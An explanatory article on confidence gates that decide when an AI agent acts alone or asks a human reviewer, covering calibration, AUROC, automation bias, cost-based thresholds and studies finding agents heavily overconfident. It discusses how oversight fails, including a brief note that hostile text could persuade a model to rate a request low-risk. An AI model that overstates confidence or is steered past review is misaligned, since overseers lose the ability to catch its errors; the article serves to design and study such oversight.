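# Confidence-gated approval of AI agent actions, and automation bias in the people who review them

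## What is a confidence gate?

A confidence gate is a rule that lets an AI agent act alone when its confidence is at or above a threshold, and sends the action to a person for approval otherwise. An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that writes text and also takes actions, such as issuing refunds, editing records, sending messages or running code. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares two simple alternatives to a gate. An organisation can let the agent act on everything, in which case every error takes effect, or have a person approve everything, in which case the agent works no faster than the person reads. A gate is a compromise between the two. Whether it is a good one depends partly on the agent's confidence and partly on its reviewers, who may trust the agent more than they should.

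### How the gate works

Suppose an agent handles refunds for an online shop, and a customer writes that a parcel never came. The agent reads the message, looks up the order and the carrier's tracking record, and proposes an $84 refund. It then states a confidence of 0.93. This self-reported or stated confidence is the probability of being right that the agent gives when asked. Ordinary code outside the language model compares the figure with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.90, the refund goes out without human review and is called an auto-approved action. If the agent had stated 0.71, the code would have held the refund in a queue until a reviewer approved, changed or refused it.

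Escalation means passing an action to a person before it takes effect. Coverage is the share of actions the gate auto-approves, and a silent error is a wrong action that it auto-approves.

A higher threshold generally makes the auto-approved actions more accurate but leaves fewer of them. Alves and Vermeersch measured this tradeoff using a small language model that answered 81% of 10,705 questions correctly. They trained a simple classifier to read the model's internal state and estimate whether each answer was right. With the threshold set so that 95% of the automatically approved answers were correct, the gate approved 62% of all answers. The rest went to the review queue, which held most of the errors. In that queue, 43% of answers were wrong, compared with 19% in the whole set. These scores came from a trained classifier, however, and a model's own statement of its confidence may do much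 worse.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) describes the same sequence for language-model agents and derives the threshold from how much harm a wrong action would do and how much a person's time is worth. The paper adds that even without a formal gate, an agent in effect decides not to escalate each time it calls a tool or commits a change without asking.

In its design guide for agents, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, advises builders to escalate to a person when confidence drops below a threshold, when the stakes are high, or when the agent has used up its permitted retries (*AGENTOPS01-BP02 Design multi-agent handoff procedures with human-in-the-loop escalation*). AWS and IBM give specific cut-offs in a reference design for the identity checks that banks run on new customers. The system approves the customer automatically above 95% confidence, runs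 further verification between 75% and 95%, and sends the case to a person below 75%. The design is a template and doesn't include a count of the errors that such cut-offs let through.

*LoMASA* (2026) describes a more elaborate gate, in an assistant that prepares price quotes for sales between businesses. The language model first makes a quick pass and decides the case if its confidence is high enough. If not, it tries again in a slower pass with pricing and capacity tools, and a salesperson handles the cases that neither pass decides. The designers chose the confidence thresholds on a set of validation cases so that at most 10% of the decisions accepted at each stage were wrong. The program calculates confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible answers, so here too it differs from a confidence that the model states.

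### Other ways to involve a person

Having a person approve every action is the oldest safeguard and needs no measure of confidence. But according to AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, sending every action to a person "produces rubber-stamp approvals".

The usual alternative to a confidence gate is a rule based on the type of action. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions by their impact and how easily they can be undone. Low-risk, reversible actions go ahead, medium-risk ones go ahead with a notice to an operator, and high-risk or irreversible ones wait for approval. Under such a rule, a database deletion always waits and a small refund always passes, regardless of the agent's confidence. A confidence gate can treat actions of the same type differently, but a type-based rule has the advantage of not depending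 on the model's judgment. AWS warns against letting a language model judge the risk of a request when that model has also read the untrusted content, because hostile text could persuade it to mark the request as low-risk. Stated confidence raises the same concern, since it comes from the model that read the customer's message.

The confidence score can also come from a separate checking model. In *Proxy Confidence* (2026), a second model scores each tool call the agent makes, and calls with low scores go to a person.

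Designers often combine confidence gates with fixed rules. The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sends an action to a person if its estimated chance of success is below a threshold, it is irreversible, or its cost exceeds the agent's spending limit. In *LoMASA*, a case that triggers a fixed rule goes to a manager whatever the confidence. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how builders equip agents, lists low confidence, sensitive data and irreversible operations among the triggers for escalation. In a combined system, the confidence gate applies only to actions that don't trigger a fixed rule.

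### From the reject option to agents

The idea dates back to at least 1970. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, published that year, the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a pattern-recognition system should decline to answer, and how its error rate falls as it declines more often. Mozannar and Sontag (2020) restate the principle in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*: if a refusal carries a fixed penalty *c* and an error carries a penalty of 1, the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − *c* confident. After Chow, work on selective prediction replaced the fixed penalty with a limit on how often the system may abstain, and made no assumption about who would handle the remaining cases. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, took that person's performance into account and called the approach "learning to defer". If a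 model is poor at detecting melanoma without pigment, but the doctor who would take over is even worse, the model should answer despite its low confidence. *Predict Responsibly* proves that the older approach is the special case in which the person does equally well on every example. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, assembled 120 papers on uncertainty in language models and agents, and found almost no agent-focused work before 2024 and fast growth into 2026.

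A gate with a single threshold is closer to Chow's reject option than to learning to defer, because it sends the reviewer every action for which the agent's confidence is too low, including kinds of cases that the reviewer handles badly. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) uses the term "dependent" for a rejector that works from the predictor's own output, as this gate does. Such a rejector can be added to an existing system without rebuilding it, but its quality depends heavily on the quality of the confidence measure.

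### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence measure can be good in one respect and worthless in another. One respect is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of cases that turn out right. If an agent states a confidence of 0.80 for each of 50 actions and 40 of them are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 30 are right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. When confidence is calibrated, the actions that pass a threshold of 0.90 will be right at least 90% of the time on average.

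Discrimination is how well confidence ranks right actions above wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the chance that a randomly chosen right action has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right action has a higher confidence than every wrong one. If an agent states confidences of 0.9 and 0.7 for two right actions, and 0.8 and 0.4 for two wrong ones, three of the four pairs of a right and a wrong action are in the correct order, so the AUROC is 0.75.

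Confidence scores can be perfectly calibrated and still not help a gate decide which actions to escalate. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can use the forecasts to decide when to carry an umbrella. Similarly, an agent that is right 95% of the time and states 0.95 for every action has zero calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5 because every comparison between a right and a wrong action is a tie. A gate that uses these scores approves every action at any threshold up to 0.95 and escalates every action at any higher threshold.

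Confidence numbers can also be poorly calibrated but still separate right actions from wrong ones. An agent might state 0.60 for every right action and 0.55 for every wrong one. These numbers are badly off as probabilities, yet a threshold of 0.58 would sort the actions without a mistake. An operator with records of past outcomes can rescale poorly calibrated numbers, but rescaling that keeps their order cannot improve the ranking, so discrimination is the property a gate must have.

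A score with a good AUROC can still work poorly in a gate, because AUROC averages over all thresholds and a gate uses only one. In the comparison by Alves and Vermeersch, four scores had an AUROC of 0.80, but their coverage ranged from 9% to 23% when each score's threshold was set to make automated answers 95% accurate.

### Automation bias and complacency

When an action reaches a reviewer, automation bias can affect the decision. Automation bias is relying on a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person follows a machine's wrong advice. For example, a reviewer approves the $84 refund after reading the agent's summary, although the tracking record one click away shows a signed delivery. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not point it out. For example, the agent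 flags the amount as uncertain, so the reviewer checks the amount but doesn't notice that the refund is going to a stranger's account.

Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its reliability warrants. Seldom inspecting a nearly perfect machine may therefore be a sensible use of a supervisor's time. But a supervisor who stops sampling auto-approved refunds after three months without apparent problems can't justify that by the system's reliability if they don't know how many silent errors there are.

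Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) writes in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that human approval must be adapted to address automation bias, which it considers a bigger concern as agents become more capable. The country's digital ministry (MDDI), in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, describes the bias as over-trusting an automated system that has performed reliably in the past. This definition also covers complacency and gives past reliability as a cause of the over-trust.

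### A running example

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a month, and 500 of them are wrong. The gate escalates 1,000 actions to reviewers, including 350 of the wrong ones. Reviewers stop 280 of those 350, so their catch rate, the share of wrong actions they see and stop, is 80%. For simplicity, the example assumes that they approve all 650 of the right actions.

| | Actions | Wrong | Wrong and stopped | Wrong and carried out |
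|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-approved | 9,000 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Escalated | 1,000 | 350 | 280 | 70 |
| Total | 10,000 | 500 | 280 | 220 |

So 220 wrong actions take effect, and 150 of them are silent errors. Coverage is 90%. The error rate is 5% across all the agent's actions, about 1.7% among those the gate auto-approves, and 35% among those in the queue.

In this example, the gate lets fewer wrong actions through than random selection would. If the operator had picked the 1,000 actions for review at random, about 50 would have been wrong, reviewers would have stopped 40, and 460 wrong actions would have gone through. Reviewing all 10,000 actions would let only 100 through, but it would take ten times the labour, and reviewers would have to stay as alert through 10,000 cases as through 1,000 to keep the same catch rate.

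The result rests on two assumptions. One is that confidence finds the errors: the wrong actions must be mostly those the agent is unsure of. The other is that reviewers stop what they are shown. If *W* is the number of wrong actions, *f* the fraction of them that the gate escalates and *c* the catch rate, then

wrong actions carried out = *W* × (1 − *f* × *c*) = 500 × (1 − 0.7 × 0.8) = 220.

Because *f* and *c* multiply, halving either one has the same effect. If the gate escalated only 35% of the wrong actions, 360 would take effect, the same number as if reviewers caught only 40% of those they saw. Improving one rate can't fully make up for the other. Perfect reviewers would still never see the 150 silent errors, and if the gate escalated all 500 wrong actions, reviewers with a catch rate of 80% would still miss 100.

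The wrong actions that reviewers approved are easier for an operator to find than the silent errors. Each of the 70 approved errors has a case file and a reviewer's name attached, so the operator can find them by rechecking the queue. The 150 silent errors are scattered among 9,000 actions that nobody examined. Both *f* and *c* also depend on the threshold, not just on the agent and the staff. A higher threshold escalates more of the errors, but it also makes the queue longer and adds more correct actions to it, which may lower the catch rate.

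## At what level of confidence should an agent ask a person?

The best threshold depends on how much a review costs and how much an error costs. Suppose a mistaken $84 refund loses the shop the full $84, and a review takes $4.20 of a reviewer's time. The agent's confidence in the refund is 0.93. Assume for now that the agent is calibrated and the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the refund goes out without review, the expected loss is 7% of $84, or $5.88. A review removes that loss for $4.20, so the agent should ask.

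In general, let *p* be the agent's confidence, *R* the cost of a review and *L* the cost of an error. Acting alone has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *L*, and escalating costs *R*. Escalating is cheaper when *R* is less than (1 − *p*) × *L*, which rearranges to a form of Chow's rule:

escalate when *p* < 1 − *R*/*L*.

An agent should ask a person when its confidence is below 1 − (cost of a review ÷ cost of an error). DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this is the only threshold that minimises expected cost for a calibrated agent. If an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 0.95. If it costs as much as four, the threshold is 0.75. The agent's overall accuracy is not part of the formula, so a more accurate agent needs the same threshold but falls below it less often.

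An operator can also use the formula to work out the relative costs that a cut-off implies. Assuming reviewers make no mistakes, the 95% cut-off in the AWS and IBM template for identity checks is right only if wrongly approving a customer costs a bank 20 times as much as a further check.

### When reviewers miss errors

Let *k* be the reviewers' catch rate (written *c* in the running example). The formula below is an extension made here, not a published result. It assumes that reviewers stop the same share *k* of wrong actions at every level of confidence, and that they never block a right one. A wrong action that reaches them still takes effect with probability 1 − *k*, so escalating costs *R* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *k*) × *L*. This is less than the cost of acting alone when the review costs less than the loss it prevents, *k* × (1 − *p*) × *L*. So the rule becomes:

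escalate when *p* < 1 − *R*/(*k* × *L*).

If reviewers catch only half of the wrong refunds, reviewing the $84 refund still costs $4.20 but prevents an expected loss of only $2.94, so the agent should issue the refund without review. The table gives the threshold for several catch rates, including 13.6%, a figure from research on people reviewing AI agents' actions.

| Catch rate *k* | Threshold if an error costs 20 reviews | Threshold if an error costs 4 reviews |
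|---|---|---|
| 1 (perfect) | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 (running example) | 0.94 | 0.69 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.136 | 0.63 | review never pays |

In the bottom right cell, the formula gives a negative number. Even if all 1,000 escalated actions were wrong, reviewers would stop only 136 of them. Stopping those errors would be worth 544 reviews but would take 1,000. At that catch rate, review can be worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth more than about 7.4 reviews.

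In the running example, the benefit of review depends heavily on *k*. Reviewers stop 280 errors in 1,000 reviews. If each error costs as much as 20 reviews, they prevent losses equal to the cost of 5,600 reviews. With a catch rate of 13.6%, they would stop about 48 errors and prevent losses equal to the cost of about 950 reviews, slightly less than the cost of the 1,000 reviews they carried out.

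Worse reviewers should see fewer actions because each review prevents less harm, which leaves only the most doubtful actions worth reviewing. The agent's errors are as harmful as before, and total losses rise. The formula compares only acting and asking. Where neither is acceptable, the operator can improve the reviews or stop the agent from taking that kind of action.

Published formulas describe a fallible reviewer differently. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, assumes that a reviewed item has a fixed chance of being wrong, however doubtful it was before review. The threshold is then 1 minus that chance minus *R*/*L*. If 5% of reviewed items are still wrong and an error costs as much as 20 reviews, the threshold is 0.90. This assumption suits a reviewer who redoes the work, such as someone who retypes an amount from an invoice,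 but a catch rate better suits someone who approves or refuses a proposed action. The difference matters most for items that are almost certainly right, because a reviewer who leaves 5% of items wrong makes a batch worse if only 3% were wrong to begin with.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, derive the break-even accuracy for a reviewer whose decision replaces the model's. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the model on the escalated cases. In the running example, the agent is right on 65% of the queue, so reviewers who decided each case afresh would need to beat 65%. Yu and colleagues tested the condition on a model that predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon. The predicted break-even accuracy was 93%. In simulations with reviewers of different accuracy, the actual break-even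 was between 90% and 95%, so a reviewer who was right 90% of the time would have made the decisions worse.

Reviewers can also block correct actions, which the extended formula ignores. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that watched an agent and, when it predicted failure, either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. The program predicted failure well, with an AUROC of 0.94, yet on a set of multi-step questions it cut one model's success rate from 64% to about 38%, because it spoiled so many runs that would have succeeded. If stepping in rescues a share *r* of failing runs and spoils a share *d* of successful ones, it raises the overall success rate only when the failure rate exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*). In a simulated household where the agent failed about 89% of the time, this break-even failure rate was 82%, and stepping in raised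 the success rate by 2.8 percentage points.

These interventions were automated, so the rates are weak evidence about human reviewers, but the condition applies to people too. If reviewers stop 80% of wrong actions and block 10% of right ones, and a wrongful block counts the same as an error, they reduce mistakes only when more than 11% of the actions they see are wrong.

*k* may not be constant either. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer whose reliability falls as escalations accumulate. In that model, the best threshold depends on the reviewer's workload, so an operator can't calculate it from a catch rate measured on a short queue.

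### Actions with different stakes

Using one threshold for every action makes sense only if every error costs the same. Suppose the shop's agent also deletes customer accounts, and a wrong deletion costs as much as 1,000 reviews. With perfect reviewers, the threshold should be 0.95 for refunds and 0.999 for deletions. If the shop uses 0.95 for both, a deletion with a 4% chance of being wrong goes ahead, which saves one review but has an expected cost of 40. If it uses 0.999 for both, reviewers check refunds with a 1% chance of error, and each check prevents an expected loss of only a fifth of what the review costs.

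Even two kinds of error on the same question can call for different thresholds. In their river example, Yu and colleagues suppose that failing to predict a dangerously warm day is 100 times as bad as having to review a prediction, and that a false alarm is three times as bad. If the reviewer is perfect, a prediction that the day is safe needs review when its chance of error is above 1%, while a prediction of danger needs review only when that chance is above 33%. These figures are illustrative, but any large difference in how bad the two errors are also leads to different thresholds.

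High stakes also make the threshold harder to apply, because the score must then separate a 0.5% chance of error from a 2% chance. Yu and colleagues trained an estimator on six kinds of uncertainty signal, and it ranked errors slightly better than the model's plain confidence, with an AUROC of 0.889 against 0.869. But it had to estimate risks near 1% from 1,195 training cases, and it sent 44% of days to review, against 31% for plain confidence. Its total daily burden was also higher, equivalent to 0.567 reviews against 0.416.

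Reversibility affects *L*. If someone can easily undo an action, the loss from an error is limited to the repair and any harm that occurs before it, provided somebody notices the error in time. If a shop can recall a refund only within a day, it loses the full $84 when it discovers the mistake a month later.

An operator can set a threshold for each type of action, as in designs that gate by severity, or calculate the expected loss for each action separately. The second method also helps when reviewers have limited time. Yu and colleagues prove that it is best to use a fixed number of reviews on the cases with the largest expected saving, which need not be those with the lowest confidence. If reviewers make no mistakes, a $2,000 refund at 0.98 confidence should be reviewed before an $84 refund at 0.93, because the expected losses are $40 and $5.88.

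Sometimes no threshold keeps both the error rate and the workload within their limits. Lonkar argues that the system is then unfit to act alone, and that the operator should not loosen the limits after seeing the test results.

### The gain from stepping in

The benefit of intervening depends on more than the chance that an action is wrong. Lin and colleagues define intervention advantage as the expected outcome if someone intervenes now, minus the expected outcome if the agent continues. They contrast opening the wrong file, which is easy to reverse, with emailing the wrong recipient, which may be hard to reverse. Even when the two errors are equally likely, stopping the email does much more good.

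In the simple model above, the advantage of a review is *k* × (1 − *p*) × *L* − *R*. If *k*, *L* and *R* are the same for every action, this advantage rises linearly as confidence falls, and a threshold on confidence can select exactly the actions worth reviewing. Lin and colleagues note more generally that a threshold on risk is optimal only if the advantage rises steadily with the risk. This condition fails when the most doubtful cases are also the ones that reviewers can't resolve. For example, if the carrier has lost a parcel's tracking record, the agent may be unsure about the refund, but a reviewer has no more information. Timing also matters, because much of the advantage disappears once the money or the email has been sent.

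Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, replayed an agent's runs in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. They replayed each run up to a chosen point and then tried three options: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert program, or quitting. Among points where the predicted chance of failure was above 0.7, handing over was the best option in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. The two kinds of case had similar predicted chances of failure, so no threshold could separate them. Recalibrating the agent's confidence cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve the decisions based on it, because rescaling leaves the order of the cases unchanged.

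Training the predictor to estimate how well a handover would turn out, instead of whether the agent would fail, did help. With the same inputs and the same type of model, the average shortfall from the best available option dropped from 0.51 to 0.09, on a scale where success is worth 1 and failure −1, before costs.

In a further test of 300 new tasks, a stronger language model, GPT-5.4, took over when called. A controller trained on the outcomes of interventions handed over 35% of the tasks and achieved an overall success rate of 45%. A controller that relied on predicted failure handed over 48% and achieved 37%. Handing over every task gave a success rate of 40%.

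The gains were small on two sets of reasoning questions, where the only help was the same model checking its own answer. The method also needs an environment that researchers can rewind, and a shop can't replay a real refund to see what would have happened. The helper was never a person, so the experiment supports the distinction between risk and benefit but doesn't measure how much human review helps.

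### The cost of wrong estimates

The formulas assume calibrated confidence. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that if an agent overstates its confidence by a constant amount, the effective threshold drops by the same amount. For an agent that always adds 0.05, a threshold of 0.95 works like one of 0.90. The agent will act alone on refunds that have nearly a 10% chance of being wrong, where the expected loss is almost twice the cost of a review. An operator who knows the size of the bias can raise the threshold to cancel it, but errors that vary from case to case are harder to fix.

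*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) puts a limit on the damage for agents that can hand over to a stronger model partway through their reasoning. As the agent works, a separate estimator updates the probability that the agent will succeed, and the agent hands over when that probability is too low. At the last step, the threshold is Lonkar's formula in different notation. It equals the stronger model's chance of being right minus *R*/*L*, where *R* is now the cost of a handover.

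Shaikh proves that, at the threshold where finishing alone and handing over have the same expected loss, poor estimates add a loss of at most *L* times the average gap between the estimated and true chance of success. If an error is as bad as 20 reviews and the gap averages 0.03, the added loss is at most 0.6 reviews per action. Over 10,000 actions a month, that comes to at most 6,000 reviews, six times what the whole queue takes in the running example. In Shaikh's simulations, the actual loss was far smaller.

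The bound holds in this form only at the correct threshold. Shaikh gives an example in which that threshold is 0.75 but the agent uses 0.5. Estimating a chance of 0.49 as 0.51 then adds a loss of 0.26 of an error, although the simple bound is 0.02. The average gap is also a stricter measure than calibration error, which can be zero even when the agent states the same confidence in every case.

Shaikh concludes that better estimates matter more than a better decision rule, and that the main danger is an agent that is confidently wrong. In a simulation, Shaikh made a growing share of the failing cases look like successes. At 30%, accuracy had dropped from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help on 37% of cases, down from 47%.

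A small test with real models used 257 programming tasks. The smaller model solved 62% alone, and handing 37% of the tasks to a larger model raised this to 75%. The larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one failed, so even a perfect warning of the smaller model's failures would not have helped with those 43.

### The thresholds that models use by themselves

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured the confidence level below which eight language models escalate a case to a person when no gate is set. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of four families: Qwen3.5, GPT-5, Llama and Mistral. The four main datasets record real outcomes or human decisions: whether hotel guests kept their bookings, whether a lender approved an application, whether readers judged a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. In a fifth dataset, used as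 a side check, the models escalated at least 68% of cases, which were moral dilemmas for self-driving cars.

In each trial, the model first made a prediction, usually using a hint that included an accuracy figure (for example, that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700). It then chose whether to act on the prediction or escalate it. The researchers varied the accuracy in the hint to find the level at which a model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

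The thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, on the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half of its predictions even if they were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold well. GPT-5-nano, which is smaller than GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. The two Qwen models differed by 25 percentage points, and the larger one had the higher threshold. None of these models is among the leading ones of late 2026, so the figures will become outdated, but an operator has no reason to assume that a newer model's threshold matches the operator's costs.

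The researchers also removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from its escalation rate. This measure is indirect because the models never stated their confidence. The inferred accuracy was higher than the actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%).

Averages could hide large errors on particular tasks. GPT-5-mini looked well calibrated overall, with an inferred accuracy of 80% against an actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 percentage points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. An agent with this pattern would send loan reviewers too many correct decisions and let wrong moderation decisions through without review.

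Telling models how bad a wrong answer is compared with escalating helped some more than others. The researchers told them a wrong answer was four times as bad, which means a model should escalate when it is less than 75% confident. They then counted how often each model made the choice this threshold requires.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Costs not stated, little or no reasoning | 62.0% | 64.7% |
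| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Costs stated and more reasoning | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless the model also reasoned before choosing. It did help GPT-5-mini at the lowest reasoning setting, though that setting does not turn reasoning off completely. With the best combination, about one choice in eight was still wrong.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) came much closer to the ideal. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked solutions that used the accuracy figure from the hint to calculate the expected cost of acting, then compared it with the cost of escalating. The model then made the right choice in 98% to 100% of cases on all four main datasets, including the film ratings, which were not in its training data.

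This success depended on the accuracy figure in the hint. Without it, the share of right choices fell to about 84% on the two datasets tested, and to between 48% and 68% when an error counted as four times as bad as escalating. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it used a made-up accuracy, typically 75% to 85%, which was usually too high. Training had taught it to apply the threshold formula but not to estimate its own accuracy.

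## Does an agent's stated confidence separate right actions from wrong ones?

An agent's stated confidence often separates right actions from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, though on some tasks it does well. In tests of coding and office work from 2026, AUROC was mostly between 0.50 and 0.66, while in a simulated online shop it reached 0.90. The stated confidence was usually far too high. In most of these tests, it referred to the success of a whole task, such as fixing a bug, rather than to each action. Task success and action correctness are nearly the same for a refund, but a long task can fail even when most of its actions are right.

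### How to obtain a confidence score

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability. This adds about one line of output per step, and it works with commercial models whose internal workings customers can't see. The extra question may distract the model from its task. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, tested three prompts with increasing amounts of text about uncertainty. Across five models and five sets of tasks, the average success rate fell from 28.6% to 27.8% to 27.0%. That drop is small enough to be chance, but with GPT-5.1 on simulated copies of real websites, the rate fell from 32% to 19%. A single number also doesn't show the reason for the doubt. A shopping agent may be unsure because many shirts look alike or because the customer never gave a size, and it needs to ask the customer only if the size is missing.

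Token probabilities are a second source of confidence scores. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Software can combine the probabilities of the tokens in a proposed action into one score with almost no extra computation, but many companies that sell access to models don't reveal these probabilities. The score also measures how predictable the action's text is, not whether the action is right. After a customer complains that a parcel is missing, an instruction to refund $84 may be highly predictable even if the parcel has arrived.

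An operator can also run the model several times and count how often it proposes the same action. If it proposes a refund in nine of ten drafts, the score is 0.9. Taking ten samples at each of 30 steps requires 300 drafts. Repeating a complete run may be impossible, as Lin and colleagues point out, because a run that sends a message or deletes a file changes the environment for the next one. Agreement also can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. If the model relies on the same outdated tracking record in all ten drafts, it will propose the same wrong refund each time.

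Finally, researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict success from the model's internal states, the numbers the network computes as it writes. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) tested a probe on three small open models that wrote system commands, database queries and Python programs. The probe averaged the internal states across a run's actions and predicted whether the run would succeed. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, compared with 0.45 to 0.70 for token probabilities. A trained probe needs almost no extra computation, but the operator needs access to the model's internals and a collection of runs with known outcomes. Mammen and colleagues used between 200 and 1,014 tasks of each type. A probe may also miss kinds of failure absent from the runs used to train it.

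### Calibration error and AUROC in ten cases

Suppose an agent handles ten refunds and gives one of three confidence levels for each.

| Stated confidence | Refunds | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The usual measure of calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of actions at each level:

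(4 × 0.20 + 4 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.10) ÷ 10 = 0.22.

Real scores take many values, so researchers group them into bins, often ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of actions that were right. The result depends on how they draw the bins, and small samples tend to inflate it. It also doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. The agent in this example is overconfident at every level, but an equally underconfident agent would get the same 0.22.

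For AUROC, the six right and four wrong refunds make 24 pairs. A correctly ordered pair scores 1 and a tie scores a half.

- Each of the three right refunds at 0.95 beats three wrong ones and ties with one, for 3.5 points each and 10.5 in all.
- Each of the two right refunds at 0.80 beats one wrong refund and ties with two, for 2 points each and 4 in all.
- The right refund at 0.60 ties with one wrong refund, for half a point.

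The total is 15 points out of 24, so the AUROC is 0.625.

The operator can recalibrate by replacing each stated number with the share of refunds that were right at that level. The 0.95 becomes 0.75, and the other two levels become 0.50. On these ten cases the calibration error falls to zero, but the AUROC is still 0.625. A gate with a threshold of 0.90 would have approved four refunds before recalibration, one of them wrong, and would approve none afterwards. Recalibration shows how risky the top group is, but it can't identify which refund in that group is wrong.

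### Estimates from coding agents

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found the same thing with real programming tasks in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark whose tasks usually require changes to several files, and had GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempt them. A separate agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work, it could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. During the work, it saw the steps so far at 25%, 50% and 75% of the run. Afterwards, it saw the finished patch (the proposed code change), and in one version the researchers told it to look for bugs before giving a number.

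The table gives the results, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where the paper reports them.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average stated chance, after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 (0.50–0.75) | 0.53 | 0.64 (0.49–0.78) |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 (0.46–0.70) | 0.51 | 0.55 (0.42–0.67) |
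| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 (0.42–0.68) | 0.57 (0.43–0.70) | 0.64 (0.51–0.76) |

All three models were heavily overconfident. Across methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 0.7 or higher, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 0.3. Estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made after it, even though the later ones drew on more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from the difficulty of the task. On one task, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a browser setting. It raised the estimate to 82% after seeing the patch, but the patch failed. Each model had only 22 to 35 successes, so the intervals are wide and the differences between before and after could be due to chance.

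Drops in confidence during a run were also a poor sign of failure. Claude's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell in 97% of runs. The drop was 46 percentage points in successful runs and 38 in failed ones. GPT's estimates also fell in most runs, with no clear link to the outcome. A gate that escalated whenever confidence dropped would therefore have interrupted good runs about as readily as bad ones. Gemini was a partial exception, as the AUROC of its estimates rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the run.

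Telling GPT to look for bugs lowered its estimates by an average of 12 points on failed tasks and 11 on successful ones, so it made the model more pessimistic without improving the ranking. With Gemini and Claude, the instruction lowered estimates more on failed tasks than on successful ones, but these differences were not statistically significant. In some cases the instruction helped a lot. One task required an online library catalogue to return a new identifier in its search results. The ordinary check gave a one-line patch an 85% chance of success because the line resembled the existing code. The bug-hunting check gave it 25% after finding that another part of the program would still leave the identifier out, and the patch did fail. The bug-hunting check cost $0.52 per task, against $0.23 for the ordinary check.

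Agreement between models was also a poor sign that their predictions were right. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction of success or failure on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of these shared predictions were right.

Kaddour and colleagues also recalibrated GPT's estimates with Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve that converts stated confidence into an observed success rate. The calibration error of the ordinary check fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the bug hunt, but the AUROC stayed at 0.58. Because the scores barely separate success from failure and 35% of patches succeed, most of the corrected estimates must lie fairly close to 35%. A gate with a threshold of 0.90 would send practically every patch to a person, which is safer than trusting the original numbers but saves no labour. If the operator lowered the threshold, the gate would choose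 which patches to let through only slightly better than chance.

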